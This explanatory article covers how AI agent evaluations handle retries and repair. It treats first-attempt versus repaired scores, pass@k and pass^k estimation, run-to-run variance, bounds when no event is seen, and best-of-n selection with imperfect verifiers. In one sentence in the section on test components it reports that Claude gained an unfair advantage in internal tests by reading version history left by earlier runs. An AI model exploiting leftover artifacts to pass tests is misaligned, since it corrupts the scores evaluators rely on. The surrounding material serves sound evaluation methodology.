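# Whether agent evaluations should score first attempts or repaired outcomes

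## What an agent evaluation measures and where a second chance can enter

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to pursue a given goal, choosing each step itself as it goes. It might search a shop's order records, edit code or book a flight. An agent evaluation gives the agent a set of tasks and reports the share it solved. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, companies consult them before buying one, and government testing bodies use them to judge risk.

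The share of tasks an agent solves depends on what happens after a failure. The agent can try again, correct its own work, take a correction from a person, or make several attempts from which someone picks the best. An evaluator can report the first-attempt score, which is the share of tasks the agent solves without retries, selection or outside correction. The evaluator can also report the repaired outcome, which is the result after all permitted retries, corrections and selections.

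### A refund that goes to the wrong customer

Suppose an online shop tests a customer-service agent. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her $40 back. The agent searches for her surname, opens another customer's order under the same surname, and refunds it. It then rereads the record and finds that the delivery address does not match. It reverses the refund, finds the right order, refunds the $40, tells the customer and closes the conversation.

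This run passes a check of the final database, because the right order shows a refund and the stranger's order looks as it did at the start, but it fails a check of the agent's first payment. Both checks are correct, and a shop could reasonably care about either.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent's service to a customer simulated by a second language model, in a fictional shop or airline. The score is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1, so the agent must pass both checks to score 1. The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct result that annotators specified beforehand. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, such as the amount of her refund.

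Under that rule, the kettle agent passes only if its reversal removes every trace of the wrong refund. If the shop's database kept a line for each cancelled payment, the final record would differ from the goal and the same conduct would fail. The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, is just as strict. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) explains that the benchmark's database check replays the agent's tool calls in a fresh copy of the environment, computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the resulting database, and accepts only an exact match with the hash of the goal state.

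Other graders also check the steps an agent takes. ToolSandbox, which *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) discusses alongside τ-bench, checks for intermediate milestones and forbidden events. If a test author forbade refunds to any account but the customer's, an agent that issued one would fail even if it later reversed the payment. The sample refund task in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* combines several checks. The database must show a resolved ticket and a processed refund, the agent must call the tools for verifying identity, paying and confirming, the refund may not exceed $100, and the conversation may not run past ten turns. The kettle agent could make all the required calls, since the list doesn't rule out an extra payment, and still exceed the turn limit because the correction used up turns. Anthropic generally advises grading what the agent produced rather than the route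 it took, since agents often find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), however, checking only the end state overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

### The parts of the test

A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a criterion of success. Here it consists of the customer's request, the shop's records and rules, and the goal state. An attempt is one run of the agent on a task, from a fresh start to submission, when the agent hands over its work as finished. The kettle agent submits when it closes the conversation. Anthropic calls an attempt a "trial" and advises evaluators to begin each one in a clean environment. In some of its internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs.

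The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs the task and records the result. As Anthropic points out, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. If the shop's harness has no tool for reversing a payment, the agent can't undo a mistaken payment even if it detects the mistake.

The harness also affects when a run counts as over, which can by itself determine the score. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a fault of this kind in τ-bench, where the grader runs only if the agent calls a tool that ends the episode or the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. One agent program finishes its work, sends a single closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply with the stop marker, so the benchmark records a zero without comparing the databases. τ²-bench likewise gives a zero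 to any run that reaches its step limit, so an agent that uses steps to check its work runs some risk of a zero.

Three kinds of check are easy to confuse:

- The grader is the mechanism that decides the official score. It can be a set of hidden tests, a human judge or, for the kettle, the comparison of databases.
- A verifier is a check that the agent or its operator can use before submission, and it can be wrong. The kettle agent relied on the delivery address. If the two customers had been relatives in one house, the address would have matched and the wrong refund would have stood.
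- An oracle is a verifier that is never wrong, and it is often the grader itself, put to use during the run. The kettle agent would have had one if the harness had compared the database with the goal state after the first payment and reported an error. A working shop has no such device, because the goal state exists only where a test author has written it down in advance.

Repair means any change by the agent, another model or a person that turns a failed submission into a success. The kettle agent corrected itself before it submitted, so its correction was not repair. If it had closed the conversation with the money in the wrong account and a supervisor had moved the money the next morning, the supervisor's work would count as repair, even though the database might look the same.

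### Why the same agent gets different results on the same task

A language model picks each next piece of text at random from a weighted set of possibilities, so a second run of a task rarely repeats the first. Yao and colleagues kept the customer's instructions in τ-bench fixed and made every database operation deterministic, but the randomness of the two models, agent and customer, was enough to make conversations differ. The kettle customer might give her order number at once in one run, so that the stranger's order never comes up, and give only her surname in another.

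Evaluators can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but they cannot remove it. Outputs vary even at temperature zero, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union develop shared testing methods. One cause is how a provider's servers process requests in batches. Different providers may also serve nominally the same model with materially different capabilities.

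An agent has a success rate on each task, and one attempt is a single sample. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average over many tasks hides how failures are distributed. One agent may fail on the same half of the tasks every time while another fails on a different half in each run, and both score 50%. Retrying from scratch helps the second agent a good deal but does not help the first. Evaluators who repeat their runs can report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all k succeed.

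### The openings, in order

A second chance can enter a score at six points:

1. Fixing work before submission: the agent checks its own work unprompted and corrects it, as the kettle agent did.
2. A fresh retry: the harness restores the starting state and the agent begins the task again with no memory of the failed run.
3. Selection among attempts: the agent makes several attempts, and a rule, a model or a person picks the one to submit.
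4. Revision after feedback: the agent learns that its submission failed, sometimes with a reason, and carries on from where it stopped.
5. Correction by a person: a supervisor reverses the refund or tells the agent which order to open.
6. Replacement or removal of a run: the evaluator reruns or discards an attempt that crashed, stalled or ended in a refusal.

Most of these are ordinary settings in evaluation software. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a package called Inspect. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the package's standard agent may submit once by default. If an evaluator sets "attempts" to three, the task's own scorer judges each submission and the agent can resume work after a wrong answer, so the scorer serves as an oracle. These "attempts" are successive submissions within one continuous run, so only the first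 falls within an attempt as defined above. UK AISI defends the option as a good model of some jobs, since an engineer can try to fix a bug several times, using tests that show whether each fix worked. The comparison fits a refund desk poorly, because the first sign of a wrong payment there may be a complaint.

Other settings can also give an agent a second chance. When an evaluator runs each task several times, UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* offers a choice of rules for combining the results into one score per task. The mean estimates how often a single attempt succeeds, while the maximum credits the task if any run succeeded. After a crash, the options in UK AISI's *Handling Errors* let the evaluator rerun the task, leave it unscored or score whatever state the agent had reached. A person can also interrupt and redirect a running agent, and UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* describes how the log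 marks such messages as the operator's. The logs record all of this, but a reader who sees only a percentage in a table cannot tell which settings were used.

### Where the first attempt ends

The workable convention is to count unprompted fixes before submission as part of the first attempt. If any mistake along the way spoiled the attempt, most agents would fail most long tasks. A coding agent normally writes drafts that fail tests, then reads the errors and edits. Extending the attempt until the task is solved would leave no failures to count. A log can at least record submission, which Inspect's agent marks by calling a special tool.

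What counts as a first attempt still depends on how the agent is defined. The leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems checked by human reviewers, lists simple agent loops alongside systems that run a problem several times and review the candidates. Such a system makes one submission, but only after making several attempts internally and selecting among them. SWE-bench keeps a separate "Bash Only" comparison for readers who want to compare the underlying language models. A first-attempt score therefore needs a label showing whether the attempt was made by a model in a plain harness or by a whole product.

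The convention is harder to apply when actions take effect immediately. A coding agent's bad draft can stay in a private copy until submission, but the kettle refund reached a stranger's account as soon as the agent called the payment tool. The run can still count as a first-attempt success. The convention is also harder to apply when a simulated customer replies that the refunded order is not hers. Her reply prompts the correction, but it comes from within the task, much as an error message does. Treating her as part of the task therefore seems better, provided the evaluator does so for every agent and records the decision.

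### Three uses of a score

People use these scores to compare models, decide whether to deploy an agent, and support a safety case. These purposes call for different ways of scoring.

For comparisons between models, the International Network recommends that evaluators always keep grading constant and standardise prompts and settings as strictly as the comparison's aim requires. If one model gets three tries and another gets one, the difference in their scores partly reflects the extra tries. Evaluators can avoid this by scoring first attempts in a common harness or by allowing each model the same number of retries.

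A test used to decide on deployment should resemble the actual job. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 notice on draft guidance for testers, the US standards agency NIST includes procurement and implementation among the decisions that evaluation practices should inform. A shop whose staff will review every refund should care about the repaired outcome and the staff hours it takes. If the agent will work alone at night, customers will get its first attempt. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws the same distinction between augmentation, where a human is in the loop and 90% accuracy may be enough, and full automation, where that accuracy may be inadequate.

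A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965, in the UK nuclear industry, and describes it as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development to decommissioning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the refund agent, the objective might be to keep the rate of wrong payments below a ceiling, and the scope might be one shop with a $100 limit per refund. Test scores would supply part of the evidence, and the argument would have to show why good test scores make it credible that the rate will stay below the ceiling in the shop. Scores seldom have to be the only evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also lists expert judgement and records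 from real operation.

How a second chance affects a safety case depends on the claim. If the developer claims that the refund agent is dependable, retries in the test can hide failures that customers would encounter. But if the claim is that a model cannot break into a computer network, a test without retries can miss an ability that a patient attacker would bring out. To estimate this kind of upper bound on what a model can do, the International Network lets evaluators adjust their prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals. That much help would be hard to justify in a test of how often the refund agent pays the right person.

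## Scoring repeated attempts with pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

An evaluator who runs an agent several times on each task must combine the results into a score. The simplest score is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the average probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the average probability that all k succeed. Both equal pass@1 when k is 1.

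Both pass@k and pass^k assume that every attempt starts from scratch. This makes pass@k a measure of one kind of repaired outcome, the result after up to k − 1 retries, with a grader that can identify a successful attempt.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p. If its attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. All k succeed with probability p^k, which is pass^k. The evaluator doesn't know p and must estimate both quantities from n attempts, of which c succeeded.

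### Estimating the scores from a limited number of runs

The standard estimator of pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early coding model Codex. The estimator of pass^k comes from Yao and colleagues, who proposed that measure in the τ-bench paper for work such as customer service, where an agent has to succeed every time. For one task they are:

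- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. Both formulas cover every possible group of k attempts from the n. The first gives one minus the share of groups that contain only failures, and the second gives the share that contain only successes. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

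Suppose a refund agent attempts one task ten times and succeeds seven times. The ten attempts form C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five. Because only three attempts failed, every group includes at least one success, so pass@5 is 1 − 0/252, or 100%. C(7, 5) = 21 groups contain only successes, so pass^5 is 21/252, or 8.3%. The scores are less extreme for k = 2. Of the 45 pairs, three contain two failures and 21 contain two successes, so pass@2 is 93.3% and pass^2 is 46.7%.

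Putting the observed rate of 0.7 straight into p^k, instead of counting, gives 0.7^5 = 16.8%, twice the proper estimate. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut overestimates pass^k because the observed rate is a noisy estimate of p, and raising it to a power enlarges the errors above p more than the errors below it. Chen and colleagues show that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k is also biased. The problem is obvious with a single attempt per task, because the observed rate is then 0 or 1, no power changes it, and the shortcut gives the same score for pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5.

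The counting formulas avoid this because each group of five is a set of five independent attempts, which all succeed with probability p^5, and averaging over many groups doesn't change the expected value. The estimate can still be imprecise. The 100% above doesn't show that the agent always succeeds within five attempts, since an agent with a true success rate of 0.7 per attempt would do so 99.8% of the time.

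The formulas also require at least k attempts per task. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100, which was practical because each sample was one short Python function. An agent run can take minutes or hours, so evaluators often run only k attempts per task. Then pass@k is the share of tasks the agent solved at least once, and pass^k is the share it solved every time.

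The best settings also depend on k. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models had its highest pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its highest pass@100 at 0.8. The higher temperature produces more varied samples, which are more likely to include a correct one. A developer who tunes the settings separately for each score can publish a pass@1 and a pass@100 that no single configuration achieves both of.

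### Two agents that both score 50%

Agents A and B both have a pass@1 of 50%. Agent A fails the same half of its tasks every time, while agent B has an even chance of passing each task.

With five attempts at each task, agent A still solves the same half of the tasks, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50%. Agent B fails all five attempts at a task with probability 0.5^5, or 3%, so its pass@5 is 97%. It succeeds in all five with the same probability, so its pass^5 is 3%.

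Which agent is better depends on the work. A programmer with a good set of tests would prefer agent B, because it solves nearly every task within a few retries. A shop might prefer agent A if the tasks it fails have something in common, such as orders paid with two gift cards, because the shop can send those to its staff and leave the rest to the agent. It can't do that with agent B, which may fail on any request. Without this division of work, the two agents would fail the same number of customers, provided each customer makes one request and the mix of requests matches the test.

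Rabanser and colleagues define a measure called outcome consistency that separates the two agents directly. It is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)^2, where p is the observed success rate on a task. A task that the agent always solves or never solves contributes 1, and a task it solves half the time contributes 0. Agent A therefore scores 1, and agent B scores close to 0 when there are many runs. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

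### What 60,000 coding attempts showed

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most published scores come from one run per task. To test how far such scores can be trusted, they combined three openly available models with two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

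Within each configuration, the best of the ten runs scored between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, and a developer who had run it once could honestly have reported either figure. With the temperature set to zero, its scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

The runs diverge very early. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, two runs had typically diverged by the fifth token at the model's usual temperature, and by the 56th at temperature zero. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a trivial difference can grow into a different plan. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on a problem in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run searched a particular file, while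 the other searched a whole directory. The first put its change in the wrong place and broke the program, while the second found the right place and solved the task.

They also calculate how many full runs a comparison needs. To detect a true difference of Δ points between two agents whose scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of σ, each agent needs about 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)^2 runs. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Many announced improvements are about one or two points. At the median σ in their data, 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

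Across repeated attempts, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Five attempts would on average all succeed on 15.5% of the tasks, all fail on 47.1%, and give mixed results on the remaining 37.4%. A reader could correctly describe this agent as solving about a third, half or a sixth of the benchmark, depending on how the agent is used. Devstral-2, a larger model, was steadier in the simpler harness, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

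### Why a power of the average gives the wrong answer

The other two scores cannot be calculated from the 34.4% alone. If every task had a success rate of 34.4%, the probability of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.656^5, or 88%, and the probability that all five succeed would be 0.344^5, or 0.5%. The measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%.

The calculation fails because tasks differ in difficulty. The formulas 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k hold for one task at a time, and applying them to the average p generally gives a different result from applying them to each task and averaging the results. Agents A and B show the two extremes. For a given pass@1, equally difficult tasks produce the highest possible pass@k and the lowest possible pass^k. Any spread in difficulty brings the two scores closer together, and both equal pass@1 when the agent either always or never solves each task.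 Milletarì and Kundu set out the right procedure, which is to compute the score for each task and then average the scores.

In practice, success probabilities vary widely between problems. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which one version of Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A hundred attempts at each would almost certainly solve the first two but would leave the third unsolved about 61% of the time.

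Differences between tasks also limit what repeated runs can establish. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how an agent performs on a whole type of work, and treats the benchmark's M tasks as a random sample of it. With n attempts per task, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average score as

(τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/n) / M

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and E[p(1 − p)] is the average randomness within a task. Extra attempts shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the average score was 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, almost three times too small. The nine runs in Bjarnason and colleagues' calculation can thus settle which agent is better on those 500 problems. They leave open which is better at software problems in general.

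### Results from newer agents

The models in that experiment are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the gaps may not persist in stronger ones. In *CUA-SWE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that repair software while watching it run on screen. They gave three models three attempts at each task, starting each attempt in a fresh workspace. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 tasks drawn from computer games on its first attempt (37.9%), 17 within two attempts and 18 within three (62.1%). It solved 10 all three times (34.5%).

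The 37.9% deserves some caution because it comes from the first run alone. GPT-6 Astra's success rate averaged 50.6% over all three runs, so two extra attempts seem to add 24 points over the first run but only 11.5 over the average run. The other two models also scored below their averages in the first run of the game tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.3% against an average of 20.7%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 17.2% against 27.6%. This shared shortfall suggests that something besides luck may have differed between the runs.

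Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report a larger set of repeats in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They built a benchmark of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and ran 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1, 66.5%, and a pass^20 of 47.5%. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 was about nine points behind on pass@1, at 57.4%, but about 30 points behind on pass^20, at 17.6%. The two metrics can also rank models differently. GPT-6 Astra came fifth among the unmodified models on pass@1 and second on pass^20.

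The table sets some of these measurements beside the values that a power of the average would predict.

| Agent and source | k | pass@1 | pass@k, measured | pass@k, predicted from average | pass^k, measured | pass^k, predicted from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% | 49.1% | 10% |
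| GPT-6 Astra on game tasks, Wang and colleagues | 3 | 50.6% | 62.1% | 88% | 34.5% | 13% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Li and colleagues | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | over 99.9% | 10.9% | under 0.1% |
| Kimi-K3, Li and colleagues | 20 | 57.4% | 93.9% | over 99.9% | 17.6% | under 0.1% |

GPT-6 Astra resembles agent A on the game tasks, since most of them are either tasks it can solve or tasks it can't. Qwen3.8-27B is closer to agent B on the business tasks. It solved nearly nine tasks in ten at least once, but could repeat its success 20 times on only about one in ten.

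Researchers disagree about whether better models also become more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task on two benchmarks. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, excluding the other 24 because they contained errors. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and the newest models did not reliably improve on it across both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run, but in different orders.

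Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. Part of the pattern may also be arithmetic. If a weak model never solves a task and a stronger one solves it half the time, consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0 even though performance has improved. Using only five runs per task also somewhat overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would average about 0.2 on this measure rather than 0, because five results can't split evenly and are sometimes lopsided.

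*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) offers evidence in the other direction. It compares two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, at finding the causes of faults in computer systems, with three passes per case. The share of cases solved at least once was only two to seven percentage points higher for Sol than for Luna, while the share solved in some passes but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. On these cases, Sol's main advantage was repeating its successes. Two models on one type of work can't overturn a pattern across 15, but they show that a more capable agent can also be more consistent.

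Training can have the same effect, and pass@k can then show no improvement. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further on tasks of this kind, and its pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu analysed the two versions and found that the difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared at pass@20. The training had mostly taught the model to succeed more often at tasks it could already solve sometimes.

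Changes to the harness can do the reverse. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 17 engineering simulation tasks, with five runs of each. All six models had a higher pass@3 with a simple agent harness than when they wrote the code in a single pass, but some single-pass set-ups remained competitive on pass^3. The best pass^3 result was 78.8%, from Claude Opus 5 in another harness.

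Agents were already succeeding inconsistently in 2024, when Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k. GPT-4o, then a leading model, had a pass^8 below 25% on τ-bench's retail tasks. More recently, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when an agent repeated tasks five times each, 24 tasks passed at least once but only 12 of those passed every time. Running each task once would not be enough to distinguish those 12 from the other 12.

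### Whether pass@k is "mostly bunk"

Because the scores can differ this much, a developer has an obvious interest in choosing the higher one. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, objects to pass@k for this reason in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. His example is an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, as often as a 20-sided die lands on one chosen number. Its pass@25 is 72% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. Almost anything can look good at some value of k, usually a fairly low one.

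He argues that people are much less forgiving. A user who succeeds once in ten tries concludes that the product is junk. Many jobs also have several steps that must all work. He accepts pass@k where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no human is in the loop, but wants anyone who uses it to justify the choice each time.

Anthropic takes a more permissive view in its guide to evaluations. It considers both measures useful and recommends choosing according to the product's requirements, with pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that need to be consistent. For coding, it says pass@1, the success rate on the first try, is often the most interesting figure.

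The measurements above support Brooker in part. Qwen3.8-27B's pass@20 of 89.4% would be very misleading for an agent that handles each customer's request once, since it would fail almost half of those requests. But a die has the same chance on every roll, while benchmark tasks vary widely in difficulty, and retries don't help with a task the agent cannot do. DeepSWE-preview's five attempts left almost half the tasks unsolved, and GPT-6 Astra's third attempt at the game tasks added only one to the 17 it had already solved. For this reason, pass@k rises more slowly than Brooker's die suggests, and the level at which it flattens out helps show what the agent can do.

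Brooker considers pass^k a much better measure for work with several steps, but it is open to the same manipulation in reverse, because a competitor could pick a k that makes almost any agent look hopeless. An agent that fails only when the 20-sided die lands on the chosen number succeeds 95% of the time, but its pass^100 is 0.6%.

Pass^k measures whether an agent can repeat the same task, not whether it can complete a job made up of different tasks. If a job consists of five different tasks drawn at random from the benchmark, and success in one doesn't affect the others, the chance of completing it is the average success rate raised to the fifth power. For DeepSWE-preview this is 0.5%, the same figure that was wrong as an estimate of pass^5. The agent's actual pass^5 of 15.5% would be far too high for such a job, because it comes largely from easy tasks the agent can do repeatedly, while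 the job fails if the agent fails any of its five tasks.

These objections apply less to Anthropic's rule, which bases the choice of score on how the agent will be used. The guide's illustration of the rule is less reliable. It says that by k = 10, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0%, which happens when every task has the same middling success rate. On the business tasks, Claude Opus 5 still had a pass^20 of 47.5%, whereas raising its average success rate to the 20th power would have predicted 0.03%.

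An evaluator also needs to check three things before applying the rule. First, one success is enough only if somebody can recognise it. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score an agent gets when an oracle that knows the tests in advance picks its best attempt, so an imperfect verifier will produce a lower score. Second, the failed attempts must do no harm, which rules out cases such as the refund to a stranger. Third, k should match the number of attempts people will make in practice. A programmer might tolerate three tries at a bug. Pass@k is also the relevant measure for an attacker who needs only one working break-in, but that attacker may make thousands of attempts.

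The two positions are closer than Brooker's title implies. Both accept retries when checking is dependable and failures do little harm, and neither gives a reason to publish pass@k alone. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together. If evaluators also state k and the number of attempts, readers can see how much an agent gains from retries and how much it depends on luck.

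### When something never happens in n runs

When all the attempts turn out the same way, the estimators give exactly 0% or 100% for every k. This would happen if a model failed a hacking task ten times out of ten, or if a refund agent completed 300 conversations without paying the wrong customer. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual estimate of the standard error also becomes zero, which makes the result look certain when it isn't.

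A simple calculation gives a more honest statement. Let p be the true rate of the event, such as a successful break-in or a wrong payment. If runs are independent, the chance of seeing no event in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean record less likely still:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs. For small n, the exact solution, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better. After ten clean runs, it gives 26%, while the approximation gives 30%.

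The same bound applies to failures. If an agent succeeds in all ten attempts, its failure rate on that task could still be as high as 26%.

The equation implies that it is hard to show that a model can't do something. At the bound, the chance of no success in n attempts is 5%, so pass@n is 95%. If a model fails ten out of ten attempts, the evaluator therefore cannot rule out, at this level of confidence, a 95% chance that it would succeed at least once in another ten. To rule out success by a realistic attacker, the evaluator needs many more attempts than the attacker will make, or some other evidence.

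The bound also depends on what counts as a run. Suppose the 300 refund conversations were ten attempts at each of 30 tasks. The 1% bound would hold for the average rate on those 30 tasks, but not necessarily for refund requests in general. If wrong payments occurred every time with one rare type of request and never with any other, ten attempts at a task would provide no more information than one. The evaluator would then have only 30 independent observations, and the bound would be about 10%. To cover the wider range of requests, using the budget for new tasks is safer than using it for more repeats.

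In Anthropic's experience, when a leading model scores 0% over many attempts, the usual cause is a broken task rather than an incapable agent. For example, the instructions may leave out a file name that the grader expects. Evaluators should check that a known solution passes the same grader before concluding from ten failures that the agent can't do the task.

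## Choosing the best of several attempts

Pass@k credits an agent with every task it solves at least once in k attempts, but someone who receives five candidate answers still has to choose one. In best-of-n, the agent makes n attempts and a selection rule picks the one to submit. The rule can use tests, a model that judges the candidates, or a vote among them.

Suppose a shop runs its refund agent five times on each request, each time in a separate copy of its records, and then carries out only the version it selects. (Without the copies, one broken kettle could produce five refunds.) The shop can calculate three scores from these runs:

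- The first-attempt score is the share of requests that the first of the five attempts got right.
- Pass@5, which researchers often call coverage, is the share for which at least one of the five was right.
- Selected success is the share for which the version the shop carried out was right.

Selected success can't exceed pass@5, because no rule can pick a right answer the agent never produced. It can fall below the first-attempt score if the rule picks wrong answers over right ones. In practice, the gap between coverage and selected success is often large. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) credits *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024) with the observation that repeated sampling raises coverage far faster than selection can exploit it.

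### Tests, judges and votes

Tests are the natural way to select among computer programs. The operator runs each candidate against the project's existing tests, or new ones a model has written, and submits a candidate that passes. This takes few resources and is repeatable, but tests cover only the cases their author thought of.

A model judge can assess work that nobody has written tests for. It reads the record of an attempt, or the state of the shop's database afterwards, and accepts or scores the attempt. But Asgari and colleagues cite studies in which model judges often accepted failed attempts at web tasks, and in which models recognised and favoured their own output. If the judge is the same model as the agent, it may also share the agent's misunderstandings. A model that misreads the returns policy when issuing a refund may well misread it again when checking the refund.

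Majority voting needs no verifier. The operator submits the most common answer among the attempts, which works when that answer is right. Suppose each attempt is right 30% of the time. If the other 70% are scattered over dozens of different wrong answers, the right answer will usually win a vote among many attempts. But if the question has a yes-or-no answer, all the wrong attempts give the same answer, so a majority of five is right only 16% of the time, and adding more attempts would lower that figure. At a 70% success rate, the same five-attempt vote is right 84% of the time. Voting makes the operator more likely to submit the answer the agent gives most often, whether or not it is right.

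Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as refund amounts. Software patches are harder to compare because two correct patches rarely have identical text.

### How a fallible verifier limits success

The limit on selection by a verifier follows from three numbers. Let p be the probability that an attempt is right, t the probability that the verifier accepts a right attempt, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A share pt of all attempts is both right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The probability that an accepted answer is right is therefore

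pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted answer is right doesn't depend on n, the number of attempts. More attempts only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something.

Suppose 30% of attempts are right (p = 0.3), and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers (t = 0.95) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). It then accepts 0.285 + 0.07 = 35.5% of attempts, and 0.285/0.355 = 80.3% of those are right. If the operator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer, up to k attempts, the probability of getting an accepted answer is 1 − 0.645^k. Multiplying this by 80.3% gives the share of tasks that end in a right answer.

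| Attempts allowed | pass@k | Accepted and right | Accepted but wrong | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 28.5% | 7.0% | 64.5% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 71.3% | 17.5% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 79.3% | 19.5% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 80.3% | 19.7% | under 0.1% |

With five attempts, pass@5 is 83%, but the operator delivers a right answer on about 71% of tasks and a wrong one on about 18%. With more attempts, pass@k approaches 100%, while the share of tasks on which the operator delivers a right answer levels off at 80%.

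Whether 18% is a good result depends on the alternative. Without a verifier, the operator would submit the first attempt every time and be wrong on 70% of tasks. With a verifier and a single attempt, only 7% of tasks would end in an accepted wrong answer, and the shop's staff could handle the 64.5% with no accepted answer. Adding four more attempts saves the staff a great deal of time but more than doubles the number of wrong refunds. A single success rate doesn't show this tradeoff, so an evaluator who scores a system with a verifier should also report how often the system submits a wrong answer and how often it submits nothing.

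Reducing false acceptances raises the ceiling far more than reducing false rejections. A verifier that recognised every right answer (t = 1) would raise it only from 80.3% to 81.1%, because rejecting a right answer usually just leads to another attempt. For 99% of accepted answers to be right at this success rate, the false acceptance rate f would have to fall from 10% to about 0.4%.

### Hard tasks and shared blind spots

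The table assumes that every task has the same success rate, that attempts are independent, and that the verifier's mistakes are independent, but any of these assumptions can be wrong.

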